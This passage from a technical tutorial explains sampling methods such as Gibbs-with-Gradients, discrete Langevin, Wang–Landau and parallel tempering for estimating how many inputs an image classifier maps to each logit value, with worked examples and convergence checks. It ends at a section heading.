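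The results can't accurately be called samples even at T = 0.00005, because the steps are large and uncorrected and the chains are short. Grathwohl and colleagues ran 20 steps per training round and restarted a chain from random pixels 5% of the time, so a chain lasted about 400 steps on average. The noise added over that many steps has a standard deviation of 0.2 per pixel, compared with 0.58 for the random starting image, so much of the variety among the results probably comes from the starting images.

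I would call these images the results of noisy gradient ascent. They show inputs to which the model gives a high density, but even if a tenth of them have a white background, such images may not hold a tenth of the model's probability. The noise may still matter. When Knopov replaced half of the noisy steps with noiseless ones and generated images from random starts, the FID rose from 52.9 to 57.8. FID measures how much generated images differ from real ones, so lower is better. Knopov didn't test whether the missing noise caused the rise or whether the step settings suited the original sampler better.

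Nguyen and colleagues used even less noise in one comparison, with a standard deviation of 10⁻¹⁷ and the full gradient. That implies a temperature of 5 × 10⁻³⁵, which is effectively gradient ascent. They argue for setting the noise separately partly because gradients computed from random batches of data are already noisy. That reason doesn't apply to most trained classifiers, which always give the same gradient for the same image.

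### Gibbs-with-Gradients

MNIST pixels have only 256 possible values, so a continuous sampler returns values between the grey levels, and rounding them can change the logit. Discrete samplers avoid this by proposing only valid images. A common one is Gibbs sampling, which picks a pixel and redraws its value from the target while holding the other pixels fixed. *Oops I Took A Gradient* (Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues, 2021) explains why this is wasteful for a model of black-and-white digits. Most pixels belong to the background or the inside of a stroke, and redrawing them almost never changes them. The pixels most likely to change are at the edges of the digit, and their positions differ from image to image.

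A better proposal would work out how much each possible flip changes the logit, then favour the flips that raise it. For 784 pixels, that would take 784 evaluations of the classifier at every step. Gibbs-with-Gradients estimates all of these changes from a single gradient. If black is 0 and white is 1, the estimated effect of flipping pixel i is

dᵢ = −(2xᵢ − 1) ∂f/∂xᵢ

This is the slope for that pixel, with its sign reversed if the pixel is already white. The sampler chooses a pixel with probability proportional to exp(dᵢ/2), flips it, and accepts the new image with probability

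min{1, exp(f(x′) − f(x)) × q(i|x′) / q(i|x)}

where q(i|x) is the chance of choosing pixel i in image x. These formulas are for T = 1. At other temperatures, f/T replaces f.

The division by 2 balances two aims. A proposal that strongly favours improvements will rarely suggest the reverse move, so the correction rejects many of its suggestions. Suppose that the sampler knew the true change Δ for every flip and used weights of exp(Δ/τ). The ratio in the acceptance rule would then be

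exp((1 − 2/τ)Δ) × Z(x)/Z(x′)

where Z(x) is the sum of the weights for all flips of x. At τ = 2, the first factor disappears. Because x and x′ differ in only one pixel, their sums are usually similar, and the sampler accepts most proposals. For the template classifier at 95 matches, half of the proposals now improve the match instead of 5%, and the sampler accepts about 96% of all proposals instead of 10%.

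A four-pixel image is small enough to work through a whole step. Suppose that an invented classifier looks for vertical lines in a 2 by 2 image and prefers them on the left. Let s be the number of white pixels in the left column minus the number in the right, and let the logit be f = s + s². A blank image has a logit of 0, a line on the right has 2 and a line on the left has 6. The slope is 1 + 2s for each left pixel and −(1 + 2s) for each right pixel. Starting from a blank (all-black) image, the sampler calculates:

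| Pixel to flip | Estimated change in logit | True change | Weight | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | +1 | +2 | 1.65 | 36.6% |
| Top right | −1 | 0 | 0.61 | 13.4% |
| Bottom left | +1 | +2 | 1.65 | 36.6% |
| Bottom right | −1 | 0 | 0.61 | 13.4% |

Suppose the sampler draws the top left pixel and turns it white, which raises the logit to 2. It then computes the gradient for the new image. Turning the same pixel black again has an estimated effect of −3, and the chance of choosing it is now 4.3%. The acceptance probability is exp(2) × 0.043/0.366, or about 0.88. The sampler can therefore reject this change even though it raises the logit, because the sampler is much more likely to propose the change than to propose reversing it. If the sampler accepts, the next step has an 87% chance of choosing the bottom left pixel, which would complete the line, compared with 25%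 if it chose at random.

The estimates in the table are all off by 1, because a gradient describes a tiny change and a flip is a large one. The correction uses the true logits, so these errors slow the chain down but don't bias it. Grathwohl and colleagues proved that their sampler is at least c times as efficient per step as one that knows the true changes, apart from a small extra term in one of their measures. The value of c depends on how fast the gradient can change. For one Ising model, a grid of interacting magnetic spins, c is 0.67 however large the grid is. For a neural network whose gradient changes abruptly, c can be so close to zero that the guarantee means little. Second-order methods, which *Beyond Reweighting* (2026) lists among newer discrete samplers, also take the change in the gradient into account.

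With 256 grey levels, the sampler must choose both a pixel and its new value, which gives 199,920 options for an MNIST image. Networks such as those of Liu and colleagues represent each pixel as 256 numbers, one per grey level, so one gradient still gives an estimate for every option. To redraw one pixel, Gibbs sampling evaluates the model 256 times, whereas Gibbs-with-Gradients needs two evaluations and their gradients. When Grathwohl and colleagues trained energy-based models on black-and-white images, they needed 800 Gibbs steps per training round to keep training stable, but only 40 Gibbs-with-Gradients steps.

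### Changing many pixels at once

Gibbs-with-Gradients still changes only one pixel per step. This is slow when pixels depend strongly on each other, since a chain may have to pass through several worse images to reach a better one. Zhang, Liu and Liu (2022), in *A Langevin-like Sampler for Discrete Distributions*, took the Gaussian formula for a Langevin proposal and allowed it to choose only valid pixel values. The formula then splits into a separate choice for each pixel:

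qᵢ(x′ᵢ|x) ∝ exp(½ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(x′ᵢ − xᵢ) − (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²/(2α))

The first term favours values that should raise the logit, and the second discourages large changes. After computing one gradient, the sampler can draw all the pixels in parallel. In the four-pixel example with α = 1, each left pixel has a 50% chance of turning white and each right pixel has a 27% chance. The proposal therefore moves directly from the blank image to the complete left line about 13% of the time, and the correction always accepts that move.

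On an Ising model with 25 spins, Zhang and colleagues' corrected sampler changed six spins per step on average and accepted 52% of its proposals. An extended version of Gibbs-with-Gradients that changes up to six spins accepted 43% and needed about six times as much computation. *Solving Integer Linear Programming with Parallel Tempering* (2026) uses a method between these two, which chooses a fixed number of variables with gradient-based weights and then corrects the combined move.

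Leaving out the correction can make results worse here too. Zhang and colleagues trained energy-based models with both versions of their sampler and estimated each model's log-likelihood on test images, where a higher value means better prediction. On MNIST digits the values were close, at −79.5 with the correction and −80.7 without it. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, they were −91.1 and −145.7. The uncorrected sampler took the same number of steps with half the computation, so more steps might close part of the gap.

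Smaller steps fix the problem for continuous Langevin sampling, but not always for the discrete version. Zhang and colleagues give an example with one variable that can be −1 or 1, and a log-probability of 2ε sin(πx/2) plus a constant. The sine curve is flat at both values, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show which is more probable. At ε = 1, the value 1 is about 55 times as probable as −1, but an uncorrected sampler spends half its time at each, whatever the step size. A corrected sampler gets the proportions right, although its proposals are no better than random ones.

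In *Adjusted Scores for Discrete Langevin Algorithms*, Gissler, Saremi and Bach (2026) replace the gradient with a quantity based on the true effect of flipping each variable. They prove that the uncorrected sampler's error then disappears as the steps shrink, provided that flipping one variable doesn't change the effects of flipping the others too much. *Fixed-point neural samplers on discrete spaces* (2026) also treats these true effects as the discrete counterpart of a gradient, and uses them to train a neural network to produce samples. But for an ordinary classifier with 784 black-or-white pixels, computing these effects takes 784 extra evaluations per step, which Gibbs-with-Gradients avoids.

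## Reaching rare logit values: Wang–Landau sampling and tempering

Estimating the output distribution requires samples at every logit value, including the rare ones. Better proposals help a chain move faster, but the target determines how often the chain visits each value in the long run. With the target exp(f(x)/T) at T = 1, only about 6 in 10¹⁶ samples from the 100-pixel template classifier have a logit of 18 or more.

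A different target distribution would provide samples at rare logit values. Suppose each image has a weight of 1/ρ(z), where z is its logit and ρ(z) is the number of images with that logit. The images at each logit value then have a total weight of 1, so a chain with this target visits all logit values equally often, and a histogram of its visits is flat. However, the weights depend on ρ(z), which is what the researcher is trying to find.

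Sampling with such weights is called multicanonical sampling, which Berg and Neuhaus introduced in physics in the early 1990s. As Iba, Saito and Kitajima (2014) explain in *Multicanonical MCMC for sampling rare events*, the sampler starts with a crude guess at the weights and improves it by counting how often the chain visits each logit value. This is feasible because the weights depend only on the logit, a single number, rather than on all 784 pixels. In one of the paper's examples, the method found random matrices with a property whose probability was as low as 10⁻²⁰⁰. For a classifier, that would correspond to a fall of about 460 in the entropy S(z).

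An early version, entropic sampling, runs the chain with fixed weights, then divides the weight of each logit bin by its number of visits and starts again. A run of a million steps can change the estimated difference in S between two bins by at most about ln(1,000,000), or 14. If S falls by 1,000 across the range, the sampler needs more than 70 such runs. Wang and Landau sped this up by changing the weights after every step.

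### The Wang–Landau algorithm

For each logit bin, the algorithm stores a running estimate of S and a count H of recent visits. It also uses an increment, which physicists write as ln f, where f is a number unrelated to the classifier f(x).

1. Divide the range of logits into bins. Set S and H to 0 in every bin, and set ln f to 1.
2. Propose a change to the current image x, and compute the logit z′ of the new image x′.
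3. Accept the change with probability min{1, exp(S(z) − S(z′))}.
4. Find the bin of the current image, which is the old image if the sampler rejected the change. Add ln f to S and 1 to H in that bin.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until H is roughly flat. In Wang and Landau's *An efficient, multiple range random walk algorithm*, this means that every bin has at least 80% of the average number of visits.
6. Halve ln f, set H back to 0, keep S, and return to step 2. Stop when ln f falls below a chosen value, such as 10⁻⁸, which takes 27 halvings.

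The acceptance formula in step 3 assumes that each change is as likely to be proposed as its reverse.

The 2 by 2 classifier that detects vertical lines is a convenient example because its 16 possible images take only three logit values. Ten images have a logit of 0, five have 2, and only the line on the left has 6. The true values of S are therefore 2.30, 1.61 and 0. The table shows a chain that starts from the blank image and flips one random pixel at a time.

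| Step | Proposed flip | Logit before and after | Acceptance probability | Result | S(0), S(2), S(6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top right to white | 0 → 0 | 1 | Accepted | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | Bottom left to white | 0 → 0 | 1 | Accepted | 2, 0, 0 |
| 3 | Top left to white | 0 → 2 | 1 | Accepted | 2, 1, 0 |
| 4 | Top left to black | 2 → 0 | 0.37 | Rejected | 2, 2, 0 |
| 5 | Top right to black | 2 → 6 | 1 | Accepted | 2, 2, 1 |
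| 6 | Bottom left to black | 6 → 2 | 0.37 | Rejected | 2, 2, 2 |
| 7 | Bottom right to white | 6 → 2 | 1 | Accepted | 2, 3, 2 |

At step 6 the proposed move away from the rarest image is rejected, but the rejection raises S(6), so the next proposed move away is certain to be accepted. With the fixed target exp(f(x)), the chance of accepting a move away from this image would be exp(2 − 6), or 1.8%, no matter how long the chain had been there.

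The estimates are still poor after seven steps, but the histogram would pass the 80% test, since the least-visited bins have two visits each and the average is 2.33. Wang and Landau avoided passing the test by chance like this by checking only about once every 10,000 sweeps, where a sweep is one attempted change per variable.

Over a longer run, the differences between the estimates approach the true differences. If S were equal in all three bins, the sampler would accept every proposal and spend 10/16 of its time at a logit of 0, so S(0) would rise fastest. Its lead would grow until it was about 0.69 above S(2) and 2.30 above S(6). From then on, the chain would visit the bins equally often and the estimates would rise together.

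Only these differences are meaningful, because every visit adds to S. They give a ratio of 10 : 5 : 1, which the known total of 16 images converts into counts. For MNIST images, the total is 256⁷⁸⁴. *Density of states in neural networks* counts weight settings, and its total is 2ᴺ for a single layer of N two-valued weights. If the sampler covers only a range of rare logits, it gives only ratios, and the total can't convert them into counts because most images lie outside that range.

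The increment has to start large. Raising S by 1,000 in one bin takes 1,000 visits when ln f is 1, but 100 billion when it is 10⁻⁸. Large increments also make the estimates fluctuate, so the algorithm reduces them later. But halving can reduce them too fast. If every round has the same length, the remaining increments have a finite sum, which may be too small to correct an error left over from earlier rounds. Belardinelli and Pereyra (2007), in *Fast algorithm to calculate density of states*, instead make the increment shrink in proportion to 1/t at large times t, so the remaining increments have no finite sum. *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations* (2026) uses this version to count ways of selecting neurons from a network.

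Because the weights keep changing, the chain doesn't exactly satisfy detailed balance, and its images don't come from a single target distribution. Iba and colleagues recommend a final "production run" with S held fixed. The visit counts H(z) from that run also correct any remaining error in S, because ρ(z) is proportional to H(z) × exp(S(z)).

### Splitting the range into windows

A single chain can take a very long time to cross a wide range of logits. Wang and Landau worked with energy, which plays the role of the logit here. They divided the energy range of a 256 by 256 grid of magnetic spins into 15 overlapping windows and ran a separate chain in each, rejecting any move out of its window.

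Each window gives S only up to an unknown constant, so the researcher has to shift the pieces until they match where they overlap. Arthur (2024), in *Exploring Network Structure with the Density of States*, discards the bins at the edges of each window, where the estimates are less reliable, and joins the pieces where their slopes agree best.

Without an overlap, the height of one piece relative to another is undetermined. Liu and colleagues had no overlap between the pieces for their second network. Their first round covered logits from about −220 to −33, where the estimate of S dropped steeply, and they then sampled the range from −30 to 20 separately. Because of the gap, the two pieces can't be used to determine how much rarer the images in the upper range are. They drew no conclusions about entropy differences for this network.

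Windows can also trap a chain. Two groups of images inside a window may be connected only by images outside it, which the chain can't visit. Replica-exchange Wang–Landau reduces this risk by letting chains in overlapping windows swap their current images. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) used it with up to six chains, each on its own GPU.

### Adding the gradient

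Wang–Landau with random pixel changes barely got beyond the most common logits of the first network Liu and colleagues tested. Their gradient-based Wang–Landau sampler keeps the bins and increments but proposes pixel changes with Gibbs-with-Gradients, which estimates the effect of every possible change from a single gradient.

The quantity to increase is now −S(f(x)), because the sampler should move towards rarer logits. A table of bins has no useful gradient, since its values are constant within each bin and jump at the edges. Liu and colleagues interpolate between the bins to get a curve with a slope S′(z). The chain rule then gives the gradient for each pixel:

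∂[−S(f(x))]/∂xᵢ = −S′(z) × ∂f/∂xᵢ

The slope S′(z) comes from the sampler's estimate of S, and the other factor comes from the network. A one-pixel change expected to alter the logit by Δ has weight exp(−S′(z)Δ/2) in the proposal. If S falls by 7.5 per unit of logit, the sampler is 20 times as likely to propose a change expected to raise the logit by 0.4 as one expected to lower it by 0.4. Where S rises with the logit, the sampler favors changes expected to lower the logit.

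This is the same proposal that Gibbs-with-Gradients would make for the target exp(f(x)/T) with 1/T = −S′(z), so the temperature in effect adjusts to the current logit. At the start, S is zero everywhere, so its slope is zero and all changes are equally likely. As visits to one bin accumulate, S rises there, and the slopes on both sides lead the chain away from that bin.

The proposals are no longer symmetric, so the acceptance probability needs the usual correction:

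A = min{1, exp(S(z) − S(z′)) × q(x|x′) / q(x′|x)}

One equation in the paper omits the minus sign and gives the log-probability as S, which would lead the chain towards the most common logits. The paper's algorithm uses −S.

Liu and colleagues used 400 bins of width 1, covering logits from −300 to 100, and started each round from a test image. They called the histogram flat when the difference in visits between the most and least visited bins was smaller than the average number of visits per bin. This rule is looser than Wang and Landau's 80% test. For example, a histogram with 60 to 150 visits per bin and an average of 100 would pass this rule but fail the 80% test.

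Any such test has to leave out bins that no image can reach, because even one bin that always stays empty would make the test fail every time. Iba and colleagues note that researchers usually can't identify these bins in advance and have to find them by trial and error.

*Evaluation of human-model prediction difference on the Internet Scale of Data* describes a later variant that changes many pixels at once. It replaces −S′(z) with a number β, drawn at random from a range of positive and negative values, and uses the same β for the proposal and its reverse. The paper reports that this makes sampling more efficient. A likely reason is that a rough estimate of S can have very different slopes in neighbouring bins. The original sampler may then propose moves that it would hardly ever propose in reverse, and the correction rejects most of them.

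### Parallel tempering

Parallel tempering covers a wide range of logits without learning any weights. It runs several chains at once, each with the target exp(f(x)/T) at its own fixed temperature. Hot chains move freely among common images, while cold chains stay near high logits and easily get stuck. Every so often, the sampler proposes that two chains swap their current images. It accepts with probability

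min{1, exp((1/Tᵢ − 1/Tⱼ)(f(xⱼ) − f(xᵢ)))}

where xᵢ is the current image of the chain at temperature Tᵢ. If the hotter chain has found the image with the higher logit, the swap always goes ahead. A cold chain can therefore receive an image from a completely different region, one that it could not have reached by small changes of its own.

The sampler rarely accepts a swap between two chains unless their temperatures are similar. For the template classifier, typical logits are 4.0 at T = 1 and 4.8 at T = 0.8, and the sampler would accept a swap between two such images 82% of the time. At T = 0.2, a typical logit is 15.2, and the chance of swapping directly with the chain at T = 1 is less than 1 in 10¹⁹.

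In *Exchange Monte Carlo Method and Application to Spin Glass Simulations*, Hukushima and Nemoto (1996) calculated that the number of temperatures should grow with the square root of the number of variables. Their calculation assumes that energy grows in proportion to the size of the system, which need not hold for a classifier's logit. They also warn that the hottest chain must be hot enough for images to leave the regions where they were trapped. Otherwise, images can travel through the whole range of temperatures and keep returning to the same region.

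Positive temperatures favour high logits, so they don't help with rare logits below the peak of ρ(z). Reaching these requires chains that favour low logits, which is equivalent to using negative T.

### Reweighting the histograms

The chains oversample images with high logits by a known factor, exp(z/T), so dividing the number of visits to each logit z by this factor recovers ρ(z) up to a constant.

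For the 2 by 2 classifier at T = 2, a long chain spends 22.9% of its time at a logit of 0, 31.1% at 2 and 46.0% at 6. Dividing these percentages by exp(z/2), which equals 1, 2.72 and 20.1 respectively, gives 22.9, 11.4 and 2.3, the correct ratio of 10 : 5 : 1.

With more pixels, one temperature isn't enough, because most bins receive no visits and no factor can correct a count of zero. *Generalized-ensemble simulations and cluster algorithms* (2010) demonstrates this on a grid of only 16 by 16 spins, where a single simulation gives a reliable estimate for just a narrow window of energies. The solution is to combine the histograms from many temperatures. *GPU accelerated population annealing algorithm* (2017) gives a formula that, written for logits, becomes

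ρ(z) = Σᵢ Hᵢ(z) / Σᵢ [Nᵢ exp(z/Tᵢ) / Zᵢ]

Here Hᵢ(z) is the number of samples with logit z from the chain at temperature Tᵢ, and Nᵢ is that chain's total number of samples. The numerator is the total number of visits to z, and the denominator is the expected number of visits to each image with that logit, summed over the chains. Each Zᵢ is the sum of ρ(z) exp(z/Tᵢ) over all logits, so it depends on ρ(z), which is what we are trying to estimate. One usually starts with a guess for ρ(z), computes every Zᵢ, updates ρ(z), and repeats until the values settle.

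The formula ignores correlations between samples. The histograms must overlap, for the same reason that Wang–Landau windows must. As with Wang–Landau, the method gives only ratios until a known total fixes the scale. *Enhanced sampling methods for molecular dynamics simulations* (2022) adds that the bins must be narrow enough for the weights to be nearly constant within each one. A related method, MBAR, avoids bins by summing over individual samples.

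The later OmniInput work uses parallel tempering with histogram reweighting, partly because this combination works with any sampler for the target exp(f(x)/T), including Gibbs-with-Gradients and discrete Langevin samplers. Sampling takes most of the time, and the processing afterwards takes only a few hours.

*Model-diff* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) also uses the estimated ρ(z) to undo the bias in the sampled inputs. It picks an output value with probability proportional to ρ(z), then randomly picks one of the sampled inputs with that value. If the estimate and the samples are good, this is equivalent to drawing uniformly from all inputs in the chosen output range.

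### Choosing a method

| | Wang–Landau | Parallel tempering with reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| What the researcher sets | Logit range, bins, flatness rule, final increment | Temperatures and how often to propose swaps |
| Target during the run | Changes after every step | Fixed for each chain |
| What the run returns | S(z), and images spread evenly over the logits | Images from a known target at each temperature |
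| How to get ρ(z) | Take exp(S(z)) and rescale | Combine the histograms and rescale |
| How to run it in parallel | Overlapping windows | One chain per temperature |

Parallel tempering has the simpler guarantee, since each chain has an ordinary fixed target and swaps preserve it. Its main weakness is that it struggles when the entropy curves upwards over a range of logits. Such a range lies between two peaks and gets few samples at any temperature, so swaps across it rarely succeed. Hukushima and Nemoto acknowledge that their method seems to work poorly in physical systems of this kind. Wang and Landau tested their sampler on one such system, a grid of 200 by 200 spins with ten possible values each. At the critical temperature, the energies between the two peaks were as little as 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ times as probable as the peaks. An ordinary chain would almost never cross between the peaks, but their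 sampler could, because its weights made the energies between them as likely as any others.

On a three-dimensional spin glass, a magnet with randomly conflicting interactions, the comparison favours tempering. In Hukushima and Nemoto's tests, tempering crossed its full temperature range much faster than an earlier multicanonical sampler covered its range of energies. Those tests came five years before Wang and Landau published their algorithm, so they are weak evidence about the newer method. Neither system resembles a neural network closely enough to show which method is better for classifiers. Iba and colleagues add that both methods appear to fail in very difficult cases.

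### More than one logit

A classifier with ten classes has ten logits, but a single histogram records only one number per image. The most direct extension is a joint histogram, in which each cell counts the images with a particular combination of logit values. The Wang–Landau steps stay the same, except that S and H have an entry for each cell. Wang and Landau did this for a spin glass, using its energy and a measure of magnetic order.

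The number of cells soon becomes unmanageable as logits are added. With 400 bins per logit, two logits need 160,000 cells and ten need about 10²⁶. Iba and colleagues describe extensions to two or three quantities, but note that adapting the weights is usually harder because each cell gets fewer visits. One remedy is to smooth the counts so that each visit also contributes to nearby cells.

Pakman and colleagues kept their joint histogram small by restricting its range. They counted a network's weight settings by training and test accuracy, using six values for training accuracy and about 100 bins for test accuracy. A researcher studying a classifier could do the same with the logits of two classes it often confuses. If only one class matters, an ordinary histogram is enough, because the log-odds of that class against all the others is a single number.

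## How to tell whether a sampler has converged

A chain has converged when it visits images in proportion to their probability under its target distribution. Tests can show that a chain hasn't converged, but they can't prove that it has, because a chain gives no information about regions it has never visited. Different tests catch different failures.

The chain may never reach part of the input space. Suppose a classifier gives high logits for "1" to real 1s and to a checkerboard pattern. If the chain finds only checkerboards, a reader will think the classifier has learned nothing about the shape of a 1. If it finds only 1s, the reader will trust the classifier too much.

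The chain may also reach both kinds of image but rarely cross between them. If 1s make up 1% of the images in some range of logits and the chain crosses over once, halfway through the run, half of the samples will be 1s. Every sample is an image the classifier accepts, but the proportions depend on when the crossing happened.

Even when the sampled images are representative of each logit, the estimate of how many such images exist can also be wrong. A Wang–Landau estimate of the entropy S(z) may stop changing before it is accurate. A reader who relies on it could then be wrong about which of two classifiers accepts more unrecognizable images.

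### The gradient-based Wang–Landau runs

The best evidence for the gradient-based sampler comes from a problem small enough to solve exactly. Liu and colleagues trained a network on 5 by 5 black-and-white digits, computed its logit for all 2²⁵ possible images, and compared the true curve of S with the sampler's estimate. After they aligned the two maxima, the curves matched almost exactly.

This rules out many coding errors, such as a wrong sign in the acceptance rule, but it is much weaker evidence that the sampler works on large images. With 25 black-or-white pixels, S can't exceed 25 × ln 2, or about 17, whereas for MNIST images it can reach 4,347. A chain that explores the small range well may still fail to explore one 250 times as large.

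On MNIST images, plain Wang–Landau failed to reach most of the logit range. In 60 million steps, it covered only logits from about −55 to −53, while the gradient version covered −55 to 18 within two rounds. A bug is unlikely to explain this failure, because Liu and colleagues had tested their plain sampler on a 16 by 16 grid of magnetic spins.

That range is slightly less impressive than it looks, because each round started from a test image. The test images already had logits between −20 and 12, so the chain only needed sampling to reach logits above 12 or below −20. Starting every chain from static would have been a harder test of whether it can reach higher logits.

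The second network, a ResNet-18, was harder to sample. In the first round the sampler got no further than a cliff in the curve of S near −33. The network's range extends past that point, since the logits of real digits lay between −30 and 20, but a reader could easily mistake the cliff for the end of the range. Liu and colleagues suspected a sharp local minimum in the network's output and sampled the upper range separately. Some logits there took a long time to reach, and the run had still not converged when they wrote the paper. Because of these sampling problems, they left the ResNet with ordinary training out of their comparison of MNIST classifiers in the 2023 version of OmniInput.

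They also don't prove that the gradient-based sampler converges. They argue that Wang–Landau and Gibbs-with-Gradients each have a theoretical guarantee, but these guarantees don't automatically cover the combination. Even the guarantee for the original form of Wang–Landau is disputed.

### A ceiling on the entropy

Anyone can check a published curve of S for MNIST images against the maximum possible value of S, which is 784 × ln 256, or about 4,347. S is at least 0 in any bin that contains an image, so its values in two such bins can't differ by more than that maximum.

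The fall of 5,500 reported in the preprint of the 2023 paper exceeds this limit. Even if every possible image had a logit near −55, a fall of that size would leave e⁻¹¹⁵³ images at a logit of 18, far less than one, yet the sampler found images there. In the abstract of the published version, Liu and colleagues report only the qualitative result that both networks map most unrecognizable images to very negative logits.

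Even if the chain missed part of the input space, that can't explain the excess. The part it reached has at most 256⁷⁸⁴ images near −55 and at least one at 18, so the same ceiling applies. Either the estimates must have been far from settled, or something in the implementation must have biased them.

Such a curve could have passed the loose flatness rule. In the first round, S in each bin is the number of visits times the increment ln f. Suppose that ln f is 1 and the visits fall evenly from 8,300 in the most visited bin to 2,800 in the least visited. The difference is 5,500 and the average is 5,550, so the round passes, because the rule only requires the difference to be smaller than the average. S then spans 5,500, even if the true range is very different. Under Wang and Landau's 80% rule, the same span would need an average of at least 13,750 visits per bin, which gives the chain more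 time to correct itself. Later rounds can also correct the error, but with smaller increments. This is only a possible cause, because the ceiling shows that there is an error but not where it came from.

The height of the curve therefore can't be taken literally, even below the ceiling, since those values, such as the reported factor of e²⁰⁰⁰ at a logit of −20, come from the same run. Its direction is more believable. Plain Wang–Landau's failure to get past −53 also suggests that higher logits are much rarer.

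An error in S affects the sampled images less than the counts. The images' logits are still correct, because the network computes them directly. The error also doesn't favour some images in a bin over others, because S gives them all the same weight. How typical the samples are of their bin depends on how well the chain mixed.

A researcher can sometimes lower the ceiling. Suppose 400 pixels of a sampled image can each take either of two grey levels, in any combination, without moving the logit out of its bin. That bin then holds at least 2⁴⁰⁰ images, so its S is at least 277, and no other bin's S can be more than 4,070 higher.

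### Why Wang–Landau errors stop shrinking

Wang–Landau estimates can be wrong even after a strict flatness test. Belardinelli and Pereyra, in *Wang-Landau algorithm*, trace this to the way the increments shrink. The estimate in each bin is a sum over all the visits so far:

S(z, t) = Σᵢ [H(z, i) − H(z, i − 1)] × Fᵢ₋₁

Here H(z, i) is the number of visits to bin z up to time i, counted without resetting, and F is the increment ln f. Repeated halving makes the sum of the increments finite, so the estimates converge to fixed values, but those values depend partly on chance visits early in the run.

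A square grid of magnetic spins is a good example because exactly two configurations have the lowest energy and exactly two have the highest, so the estimates of S at those two energies should be equal. In a real run they settle at different values, and further sampling hardly changes them.

Belardinelli and Pereyra measured this on an 8 by 8 grid, for which the exact answer is known. The error at first fell in proportion to √F, then levelled off at every flatness requirement they tried, from 70% to 99%. *Convergence of Stochastic Approximation Monte Carlo and modified Wang-Landau algorithms* (2017) explains that a stricter requirement lowers the remaining error but doesn't remove it. Adding more chains doesn't remove it either. According to *On the non-convergence of the Wang-Landau algorithms with multiple random walkers* (2016), the algorithm fails to converge whenever the increment shrinks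 exponentially with the number of rounds, whatever else is changed.

A curve that has stopped moving is therefore poor evidence of convergence, because it would stop moving anyway.

*Analysis of the convergence of the 1/t and Wang-Landau algorithms* (2008) points out that the observed saturation contradicts earlier arguments by some theorists that the algorithm converges. *Convergence and Refinement of the Wang-Landau Algorithm* states convergence only as a conjecture, for a "proper choice of parameters", and gives no bound on the error. Repeated halving may not be a proper choice, which may explain part of the disagreement.

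The 1/t version of the algorithm, mentioned earlier, fixes this. Belardinelli and Pereyra measure time t as the number of attempted moves divided by the number of bins. They halve F as usual until it falls to 1/t, then set it equal to 1/t for the rest of the run. In their tests the error fell as 1/√t, so a run four times as long has half the error. They also tried increments of 1/tᵖ, and found that the error levelled off again when p was above 1 and fell more slowly than with 1/t when p was below 1.

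But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows very slowly, so switching to 1/t can't correct a curve that is wrong by more than a thousand. If a run continues until t is a million times larger than at the switch, S rises by an average of only about 14 per bin, or about 1,020 in total across the 74 bins between −55 and 18. Even if the whole rise went to a single bin, it wouldn't make up for an excess of 1,153, so the early rounds, with their large increments, have to get the overall shape right.

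### Several chains, R-hat and round trips

A simple way to detect poor mixing is to run several chains from very different images, such as static, a real 0, a real 1 and an all-black square. The chains should eventually give the same estimates. For Wang–Landau, this comparison works best in the final production run, when S is fixed.

Statisticians summarize the comparison with a number called R-hat. For some measured property of the images,

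R̂ = √{[((n − 1)/n) × W + V] / W}

where n is the number of samples per chain, W is the average variance within the chains, and V is the variance of the chains' averages. If the chains agree, V is small and R̂ is close to 1. Older guides accept values up to 1.1, while newer ones often ask for less than 1.01.

R̂ can be close to 1 for one property of the images and much higher for another. For example, four long chains might all have an average logit of 5, with similar spreads, so that R̂ for the logit is about 1. But in two of the chains, dark pixels make up 20% of the average image, and in the other two they make up 80%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points within each chain. For the fraction of dark pixels, W is then 0.0025, V is 0.12 and R̂ is 7. The chains have found two separate kinds of image with the same average logit, and someone who checked only the logit would miss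 this. It's worth computing R̂ for several properties, including overall brightness and similarity to an average digit.

R̂ can't detect a region that every chain has missed, so the starting images should include examples from every region the researcher already knows about. Real digits are useful starting points, even if the chains soon move away from them.

The effective sample size, which discounts the number of samples for their correlation, can be similarly misleading. A chain that has visited only dark images can have an effective sample size of 5,000 for brightness, because the calculation includes only the variation among those images. Spacing the samples widely doesn't solve this. Liu and colleagues kept one image every 50,000 pixel changes, which helps if the chain moves freely but not if it stays in one region of the input space.

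For a flat-histogram sampler, the number of round trips between the lowest and highest logits is often more informative. Belardinelli and Pereyra note that the time needed for such crossings limits every algorithm of this type. As a rough example, suppose the weights are already perfect, so the chain wanders up and down the logit range at random, and a typical pixel change moves the logit by 0.01. The distance from −55 to 18 is 7,300 such steps, and a random walk needs about the square of that, or 53 million steps, to cross it. On these assumptions, a run of 60 million steps would cross the range about once, far too few times to estimate any proportions.

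### Tests with known answers

Checking every image becomes impractical soon after 25 or 30 black-and-white pixels, but some larger problems also have exact answers. For the template classifier, whose logit depends only on the number of matching pixels, a formula gives ρ(z) for any number of pixels. For a linear classifier with whole-number weights, a computer can calculate ρ(z) exactly by starting with the counts for one pixel and adding the others one at a time. A researcher could use such a classifier to test whether a sampler recovers the right curve for 784 pixels with 256 grey levels, where S can fall by thousands. The test would be a poor check on whether the sampler gets trapped, because a linear classifier has no isolated peaks.

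Another check uses symmetry. *Density of states in neural networks* counts the weight settings of small networks by how many training examples they get wrong. In a single-layer network, reversing the sign of every weight switches every answer between right and wrong. As many settings therefore make 10 mistakes out of 100 as make 90, and an accurate Wang–Landau curve must be symmetric.

A trained image classifier usually has no such symmetry, but it's easy to construct one. Let x̄ be the photographic negative of image x, and sample

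h(x) = f(x) − f(x̄)

instead of the original logit f(x). Replacing an image with its negative reverses the sign of h, so the number of images at h = 5 must equal the number at h = −5. This tests the sampler on the real network at full size. A lopsided estimate is certainly wrong, though a symmetrical one can be wrong too.

Liu and colleagues write that representative inputs from different samplers should also have the same distribution. This follows if each sampler gives equal weight to all images with the same logit and mixes well. Agreement is stronger evidence of convergence when the samplers would fail in different ways. Two samplers that follow the gradient one pixel at a time may get stuck in the same place, so comparing Wang–Landau with parallel tempering, which swaps whole images between chains, is a stricter test.

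### Stopping rules in Bayes-TrEx

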